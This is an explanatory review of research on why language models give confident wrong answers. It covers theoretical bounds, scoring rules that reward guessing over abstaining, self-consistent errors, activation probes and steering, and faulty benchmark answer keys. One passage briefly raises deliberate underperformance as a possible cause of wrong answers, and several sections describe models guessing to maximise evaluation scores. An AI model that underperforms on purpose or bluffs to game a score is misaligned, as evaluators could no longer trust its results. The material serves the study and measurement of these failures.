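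If the model is certain of one wrong date, the classifier accepts that date and rejects the true one, so err_class is slightly above 1/2. But δ is 1, because the model puts all its probability on a date that has none in the training distribution. The bound therefore drops to zero, even though the model is always wrong. The inequality explains why a calibrated model guesses wrongly at low confidence, but not why a model would be sure of a wrong answer.

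### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the inequality to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so that knowing a thousand birthdays does not help with the next. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with an answer or an "I don't know", and let sr be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

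err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The usual summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18%. With one million examples it gives only 8%.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound, using a model that memorises every answer in its training text, including those that appear only once. That model errs only on questions whose answers the text never gave, so the theorem does not imply that models get wrong the facts they saw once. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many are missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if many species in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others.

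The error rate also assumes that questions are asked as often as they appear in the training text. SimpleQA's filter left it with much harder questions than such a sample would have, so the formula does not predict a model's score on SimpleQA.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, discusses cases where the bound is uninformative. Country capitals appear so often that sr is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Authors repeat references to their books and articles on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. This is consistent with a lower bound, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such records.

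A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error, so the theorem also does not show that false answers are inevitable. Such a program has a large δ, but a finished assistant does not have to stay calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that a small model can more easily identify its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to determine whether its ability is sufficient for each question.

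### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave some.

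On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. OpenAI's older o4-mini declined only 2.6%, and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher by accuracy despite making far more errors. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, stating that only correct answers would receive credit. GPT-5-mini's knowledge had not changed, but it now declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while its errors more than tripled to 76.7%. Roughly 9% of the additional answers were right.

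Their alternative is to set a confidence level t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, at 0.75 it is three (the 2025 paper misprints this as two), and at 0.9 it is nine. With the nine-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average by answering. At 90% it breaks even, and at 95% it gains half a point.

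In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in each question. At the levels equivalent to penalties of three and nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at the nine-point level (t = 0.9) means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. This method tests overconfidence without using stated percentages, which are distorted by rounding and prompt effects.

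The scoring argument explains why a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. High stated confidence in that guess needs another cause, such as post-training, which inflates the percentages a model reports and concentrates its probabilities.

### Guesses, learned falsehoods and badly represented tasks

A guess at a rare fact should vary from one sample to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Because the three answers differ, sampling agreement is low, regardless of any confidence percentage the model might have given with each.

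The scatter can be narrower than this. If a model has learned roughly when an artist was active, its answers will fall among a few years, and post-training can turn a slightly higher probability for one of them into a nearly constant answer. A repeated answer therefore doesn't prove that it was in the training data.

Falsehoods in the training text lead to high confidence much more directly. The theorem assumed that there were none, but a base model learns to match its text whether or not it is true. If nine out of ten pages about a town copy the same wrong founding year, a model that matches them perfectly gives that year a probability of 90%, so it is badly miscalibrated to the facts even though it is calibrated to the text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It probably does less to correct a wrong founding year, because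 few human raters would notice the error.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one (counting ties as half), was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance level. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.77 to 0.92.

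Letter-counting errors are different because the question contains the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but it answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and can't directly access the letters inside each one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly.

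A poor representation causes errors whatever the training data. For example, a trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If that probability is q, and the only other ending is "his mind", the model's error rate is 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages to one half for every q. The model can have low confidence in both cases, or full confidence in both and be wrong in one, so a poor representation does not by itself predict high or low confidence. In the letter-counting trials, the answers varied, but within a narrow range.

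| Source of the error | Repeated samples | Confidence to expect | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a rare fact | Usually scattered | Low agreement, though the stated figure may be high | Ask many times in new conversations |
| Learned falsehood | Nearly always the same | High on most measures | Search for the false answer in public text |
| Badly represented task | A few wrong values in the trials above | Varies | Have the model spell the word out first |

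The check in the last column matters because the pattern of samples is only a clue. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause, which may be a gap in knowledge or a fault elsewhere in the model.

### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that sampling cannot expose. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They counted any other wrong answer as an inconsistent error. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

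This definition includes some self-consistent errors where the model gives a fair amount of probability to another answer, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favors the likelier answer. For a single token, that temperature squares each probability and rescales the results. If a model is split 90 to 10 between two one-token answers, the likelier one rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples give it about 83% of the time. At a temperature of 1, that would happen only 21% of the time.

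Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine sizes of model, from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 90 and 60, the large model makes far fewer errors overall, but the share it repeats every time is 40%, compared with 17% for the small model.

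False answer keys could produce the same pattern, because they remain when models improve. Tan and colleagues checked 300 grades and found one disagreement with a human, but that check tested the grading, not the answer keys. Different models seldom shared their self-consistent errors, which is better evidence against false keys as the main cause, because models that knew the truth would all contradict a false key in the same way.

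They then tested how well several methods separate wrong answers from right ones in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the ranges of AUROC over the four models and two question sets:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
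| Probe on the same model | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probes on both models | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If the model repeats every one of these errors, their entropy is zero, and no right answer can have less. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so a value of 0.45 means that about 90% of right answers have zero entropy. The other rows are more informative because P(True) and a probe don't have to fail by definition. Both did clearly worse on self-consistent errors, so the models' internal activations also contained less evidence of a mistake.

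For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the first model's probe. The probes in the table were trained on one question set and tested on the other, which makes it less likely that they only learned the quirks of one set. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. Large models from a different family helped most, but even a three-billion-parameter model helped somewhat. The second model needs open weights, but the first doesn't if the analyst uses only the second model's probe.

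Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes. They suggest that the errors may come from misconceptions in the training data, which would fit learned falsehoods, or from biases introduced by later training, which would fit sharpened guesses.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in that study date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested newer ones, including two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Comparing a model with itself removes the differences in size and training that complicate most comparisons between reasoning and chat models. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer:

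C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong samples and n(a) the number that give the wrong answer a. If eight wrong samples split six, one and one, C is 30/56, or 0.54.

Reasoning made errors much rarer, but those that remained were more likely to recur. The share of problems with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The average C rose in all ten comparisons, which covered both model sizes and five sets of maths and multiple-choice problems. For the larger model on a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Many of the individual differences were uncertain, but their direction stayed the same when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

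Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why a model's samples agree on the same wrong answer. They used separate runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. For five recent Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78% on competition maths. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the gap may not be due to the model. In most cases, a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain the agreement, and drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely.

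Neither study used short factual questions. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes closer, although they designed it to test scoring rules. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The wrong answers that remained are mostly ones that the model gave twice. Kalai and colleagues report accuracy and a score that deducts one point per error, and the difference between the two gives the error rate:

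| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of remaining answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. Two matching answers are a much weaker test than Tan and colleagues' sixteen, so many of the remaining errors would probably vary with more sampling. Others may be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, particularly for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the fewest errors left. Still, more than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 gave twice were marked wrong, so agreement between two samples is a poor reason to assign a short answer 95% confidence.

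## Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence to a question it normally answers correctly. Teaching it the fact would not help, because it already has the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) designed a test that finds such errors and measures how certain the model is of them.

### The test

The questions come from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short answers. The test has four steps:

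1. The model sees three worked examples and answers the question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. If all six answers match the key exactly, the researchers count the fact as known.
2. They ask the question again at temperature 0, with a new opening text and only one worked example.
3. They keep the item if the key does not appear in the first ten tokens of the new answer.
4. They measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and keep the item if it exceeds a threshold.

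Simhi and colleagues used two opening texts. In one, a child asks for help with the hard parts of a school project. The other, which contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes, describes Alice and Bob, two students preparing for a difficult test. Alice is the smarter of the two, and Bob, who only needs to pass, gives the answers.

To avoid counting correct answers as errors, the researchers excluded synonyms of the reference answer, close spellings of it, and replies without an answer, which together made up 10 to 45% of the candidates. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the school-project text, this left 643 errors and 17,180 correct answers on TriviaQA, an error rate of 3.6%. The rate on Natural Questions was 9.6%.

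They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold is the value t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t).

An invented example with 100 wrong and 100 right answers shows how this works:

| Threshold | Wrong answers above it | Right answers below it | Sum |
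|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 40 | 52 |

The rule gives a threshold of 0.5, so 20% of the errors count as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because the natural ratio makes the threshold too lenient. If the example had 2,500 right answers instead of 100, the sums would be 340, 645 and 1,012. The rule would then give a threshold of 0.3, and 40% of the errors would count as certain.

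Right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, so some errors will nearly always exceed a threshold of this kind, and the interesting result is how many do.

### How certain the errors are

Between 10 and 40% of the errors exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. In base Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors on TriviaQA had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. In the one available comparison of model sizes, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters made its errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

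"Certain" has a weaker meaning here than in an evaluation with a 95% threshold. Simhi and colleagues print one certain error from base Gemma with a first-token probability of only 31%, and another from base Llama with 42%. The 10 to 40% range is therefore the share of errors that look like right answers by that model's standards, not the share above 95%. The printed errors from instruction-tuned models, at 89, 98 and 99%, are closer to what an analyst would call confident.

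Errors might also pass the threshold by accident. To check this, Simhi and colleagues compared the certain errors from the school-project text with those from the Alice–Bob text. They measured overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. If each list had 100 items, 43 would be on both, compared with about 7 by chance.

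This comparison somewhat overstates the case. The same question is likely to produce similar certainty in both contexts, so the least certain errors should recur as well. For Llama on TriviaQA, their overlap was 18%, or about 30 shared items between two sets of 100. The certain errors still overlapped more than the least certain ones for every model and both question sets, and the difference was large for instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA (36% against 14%). So the certain errors are not noise, and a confident error that recurs under a second prompt may still concern a fact that the model knows.

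### Knowledge and certainty as two axes

A follow-up from October 2025, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts wrong answers into a grid:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Fact unknown | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A fact counts as unknown if none of the six answers matches the key. For Llama, 66% of the TriviaQA facts were known, 31% were unknown, and 3% fell in between. On Natural Questions, 31% were known and 64% were unknown. The bottom row of the grid contains both guesses and learned falsehoods, so "uninformed guess" is an imprecise label for its first cell.

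*HACK* also tried many more opening texts, including ten with instructions to answer truthfully, ten written in the voice of a character, and a set meant to resemble ordinary requests. Across these, the models got between 3.7 and 13.9% of known facts wrong. For instance, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when given the usual three examples, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

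Under the ordinary-looking requests, models were certain in 9 to 43% of their errors on known facts. Multiplying this share by the error rate on known facts gives a rough estimate of how common the top left cell is. With certainty measured by first-token probability, base Mistral got about 5% of known TriviaQA facts wrong and was certain in 18% of those errors, which is roughly one known fact in a hundred. The same calculation gives nearly four in a hundred on Natural Questions. Both results are approximate because the two rates come from slightly different sets of prompts.

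### Checking the labels by steering

To test whether the known and unknown labels reflect something inside the model, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. They averaged the activations at the last answer token over right answers (F) and over wrong answers (H), and then shifted the activations E of 48 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens:

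E′ = E + 5 × (F − H).

They did this separately for errors on known and unknown facts. The shift adds no outside information, so it should help mainly when the model already stores the answer.

The paper summarises the result as repairing up to 22% of errors on known facts and under 8% of errors on unknown ones. Its tables show ranges of 7 to 23% and 2 to 7% across all models, prompts and question sets. This is good evidence that the labels separate two kinds of item, but weaker evidence that the vector points towards truth. A known answer is by definition one that the model gives in another context, so almost any disturbance might bring it back more often than an answer the model never gives.

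Steering is also a weak remedy because it makes some right answers wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about facts it knows and gets 50 wrong. If steering corrects 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 2% of the 950 right ones, the model gains 10 right answers and loses 19.

### Is the model playing a part?

The obvious objection to the Alice–Bob text is that it prompts the model to make mistakes. A base model could reasonably continue a text about a weak student facing a hard question with a wrong answer. A high probability would then measure the model's certainty about what Bob would say. The child's request is less suggestive, but its speaker also finds the material hard.

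*HACK* allows a direct check, because the truthful instructions contain no weak student. These are the shares of known facts that each base model got wrong:

| Model | TriviaQA, truthful | TriviaQA, Alice–Bob | Natural Questions, truthful | Natural Questions, Alice–Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

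Most of the errors occur without the weak student, so role-play can explain only a minority of them, though it could matter more for the high-confidence errors. The figures of 9 to 43% are averages over seven groups of "realistic" prompts, two of which are the Alice–Bob text and the school project. Deliberate underperformance could also produce right answers in one context and confident wrong ones in another, but showing that it did would require separate evidence.

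A difference in prompt format fits the table better. Every changed context also reduced the number of worked examples from three to one. When Simhi and colleagues varied the settings of their knowledge test, most changes hardly affected which facts counted as known, but removing the examples reduced agreement on those facts to about 80%. Some errors blamed on the context may therefore come from the format of the prompt. The right baseline would be the question without the added context, after a single example.

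### What counts as known, and as wrong

A model can also give six matching answers without knowing a fact well. Suppose it puts 60% probability on the right one-token answer and 40% on a wrong one. Its answer at temperature 0 is then right, and each sample at temperature 0.5 is right 69% of the time. All five samples match the key in about 16% of such cases, and in those cases the fact counts as known even though the model was almost evenly split. A small change in the prompt can make it choose the wrong answer. However, near ties like this would mostly produce low-confidence errors, so they are a poor explanation for a wrong answer at 98%.

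The test can also miss knowledge. *HACK* cites 2025 work by Gekhman and colleagues showing that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to write it. The test puts such facts in the unknown row, and they may account for some of the few percent of unknown errors that steering repaired.

Another problem is that any mismatch with the key counts as an error, and two of the six printed examples are defensible answers. One question asks who played the mom on *Lost in Space*. The key is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and instruction-tuned Gemma answered Molly Parker with a probability of 89%. Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake. Another question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The key is "biodiversity", but base Gemma answered "species richness", which is the better term.

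Simhi and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen errors for *HACK* and found only one that was essentially correct. With so small a sample, though, the true rate could be as high as 13%. Defensible answers are also likely to be more common among the high-certainty errors, because the evidence that makes an answer defensible can also raise the model's certainty in it. If 10 of 100 errors were defensible, and all 10 were among the 25 most certain, 40% of those 25 would not be real errors.

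All the models in both papers date from 2024 and have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The rates may be quite different for the much larger models companies now offer.

### How a model recognises a name

The experiments above measure how often a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, but they do not explain why it answers instead of declining. Research on the internal workings of models partly explains this.

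Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of familiarity in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

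Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In a question about LeBron James's birth, the "known" feature was active at the end of his name. The "unknown" feature was active for Wilson Brown, an invented player, and for "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity.

These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the chat model to refuse using a signal that the base model already had.

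Strengthening the "unknown" feature triggered refusals and also reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. A context that made a familiar name look unfamiliar could in principle block recall of a known fact in the same way, though in these experiments the researchers changed the activations directly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model declines to answer by default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something familiar activates features that suppress this default, which lets the model answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined to answer in a test with the invented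 name Michael Batkin, but began to make things up once the researchers artificially activated the signals of familiarity.

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact being asked about. It may have learned a scientist's field and nationality but not the year of a minor prize. Recognising the name suppresses the refusal, so the model guesses. This predicts confident errors about obscure details of well-known people, and refusals for unknown people. For short items, it suggests comparing errors by the subject's fame as well as the fact's rarity.

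A model can also be familiar with an entity and still store a false fact about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the features for known entities also affected this false belief.

### When a stronger association wins

The model in Simhi and colleagues' test had given the right answer six times, so a missing fact cannot explain its errors. Competition between answers is a more plausible explanation. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives the example of a prompt describing Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. The description activates associations with a much more famous technology entrepreneur, and these are strong enough to make "Elon Musk" far more probable than "Elon Ganor", even though it is the wrong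 answer.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a strong association overrides the one detail in the question that should have ruled it out. Two of the printed errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* look like this. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, instruction-tuned Mistral answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 99%. Base Llama named Miley Cyrus as the writer of "The Climb", which she sang but did not write. Each answer is the person most closely linked to the work, and the verb in the question had no effect. An easy way to test for this is to change the verb, since a model that names Rowling as the book's author, publisher and editor is responding to the title alone.

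### Traces of the error inside the model

A model's activations may show uncertainty even when its output looks certain. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat version of Gemma that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. Little of this kind of signal may reach what the model says about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure that it knew a given entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

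*HACK* compared several methods of detecting a mistake and withholding the answer, including on errors that models make with high certainty about facts they know. Methods based on sampling or entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on these, as one would expect. Prompting the model to reconsider did worst. Probes on the activations lost little accuracy, and one trained with extra examples of these high-certainty errors did 1 to 5% better than existing methods. Probes trained on one kind of opening text worked nearly as well on the others, which suggests that the errors have something in common inside the model regardless of the wording that triggers them.

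## Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and faulty grading

Faulty questions, answer keys or grading usually affect a minority of items, but they can account for most of a strong model's confident errors.

### Why confident errors collect wrong keys

Take 1,000 items of which 50, or 5%, have a wrong key. A model that contradicts 95% of the wrong keys and 5% of the sound ones gets 47.5 wrong marks from each group, so half of its marked errors fall on wrong keys. If it contradicts 99% of the wrong keys and 1% of the sound ones, the share rises to 84%. For a weak model, the same 50 keys hardly matter:

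| Model | Contradicts wrong keys | Contradicts sound keys | Errors on wrong keys | Errors on sound keys | Share on wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 40% | 45 | 380 | 11% |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Very strong | 99% | 1% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

A confidence threshold can again raise the share of apparent errors that come from wrong keys. Suppose the strong model's confidence is above the threshold on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and that the model is right whenever it contradicts a wrong key. It then has 38 confident apparent errors on items with wrong keys and 9.5 on items with correct keys, so the share is 80%. If its confidence were also above the threshold on 80% of its wrong answers, the share would stay at 50%. High confidence is a sign of a wrong key only to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than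 in its wrong ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a general formula. (This is Haolin Guo, not the Guo of the 2017 calibration paper.) It applies to any failure screen, meaning a rule that keeps only the items that models get wrong:

θ = π × c / f.

Here π is the share of wrong keys in the whole evaluation, c is the share of wrong-key items that survive the screen, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong keys among the survivors. In the example with the confidence threshold, π is 5%, c is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, and f is 4.75%, so θ is again 80%.

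Since c cannot exceed 100%, θ cannot exceed π/f, which gives a quick upper limit for a real evaluation. Wei and colleagues estimated from a quality check that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. GPT-4o got 60.8% of SimpleQA wrong, so if that estimate is right, faulty items explain at most 5% of its errors. When Kalai and colleagues discarded inconsistent answers in an experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was marked wrong on only 9% of the questions, and faulty items could account for almost a third of those.

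The true share may be well below the limit, because an answer key can repeat a common mistake that the model has also learned. The model's answer then matches the key, and the grader marks a wrong answer as correct.

### The effect measured on images

To measure the effect, Guo used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog. Other researchers have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images left after any screen. According to the relabelling that Guo relies on most, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50, a standard classifier, gets wrong. All 66 classifiers in Guo's main group failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label.

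With these figures, the formula implies that the screen keeps only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A softer rule selects nearly as many wrong labels. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the official label and kept the same number from the bottom, and 58% of these were mislabelled.

Wrong labels can be even more concentrated among shared errors in a clean evaluation. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the most common human judgement. Guo's strictest screens selected between 13 and 36 test images, and about half of those had wrong labels. Good classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR image, so mislabelled images make up much of what they all get wrong.

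ImageNet-A, a published test set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, shows no such enrichment in wrong labels. One annotator judged 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 they could decide, about the same as in ImageNet itself. Because 60 images were left undecided, the true share among the 200 could be anywhere from 7 to 37%. There is good reason to expect a low figure, though. After the classifier had failed, people picked out clear photographs for ImageNet-A, which should have removed many bad labels. The classifier could also choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied this rule to ImageNet, 24% of the images that passed the screen had wrong labels, whereas the trend from the other screens predicted 60%. The restriction let fewer images through without favouring mislabelled ones. The same might happen with multiple-choice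 questions, because a model cannot contradict a wrong key with an answer that is not among the options.

Of Guo's datasets, VQA v2, in which people and models answer questions about pictures, comes closest to short questions. Ten people answered each question, and the most common reply became the key. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten gave that reply. Among questions that all six tested models failed, the share was 66%. This share measures disagreement between people, which may come from an unclear question as easily as from a wrong key. On AdVQA, a similar set whose builders collected questions that fooled models and then removed the invalid ones, the share was only 10.5%.

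All of these are image tasks, and Guo's companion paper on the answer keys of text evaluations was still in preparation. The formula is arithmetic, so it also applies to text evaluations, but estimates of how large the effect is for them have to come from other studies.

Wrong keys also give models undeserved credit. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet photographs in a test set called ImageNet-Hard had no correct label among the accepted answers. Accepting the true labels as well as the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the true labels, on the images that had one, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 13% of the answers first marked correct were now marked wrong. Correcting the key only for items the model was marked wrong on would have missed those losses.

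### Wrong keys in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, are faulty. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject and traced them to their original source where possible. They sorted the faults into unclear questions, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and wrong answer keys.

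Faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology as a whole and 91% on the 43 sound questions. If both scores refer to the same 100 questions, about 4 of the 40 answers marked wrong were on sound questions and about 36 (90%) were on faulty ones. The model was also marked right on about 21 faulty questions. Some of these were unclear but had a reasonable key, and on others the model may have matched a wrong key.

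Many of the errors look like copying mistakes. For example, the source gives B as the answer, and MMLU has C. In college chemistry, a program had split questions that ran over several lines, so part of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. In a formal logic item, "(F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C" is marked correct and "F ∧ L ∧ ¬C" is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing. A model that is accurate on the subject will assign full confidence to answers that keys like these mark wrong.

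Memorisation can hide a wrong answer key. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the official key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions and their keys during training. A model that has memorised a wrong key is marked correct, so an analyst who reads only its errors will miss the fault. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), another project to clean up evaluations, has the same limitation because its reviewers mostly inspected questions that at least one model had failed, although they relabelled every item they kept in a set of questions about pictures.

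### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard evaluations are more likely to have wrong answer keys because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for the strongest models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of them, accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle them.

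Some of the revisions changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect scoring. For the items where the question or the key changed, these are the results of six models on the text-only questions before and after the revision:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
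| Qwen3-Max | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 |
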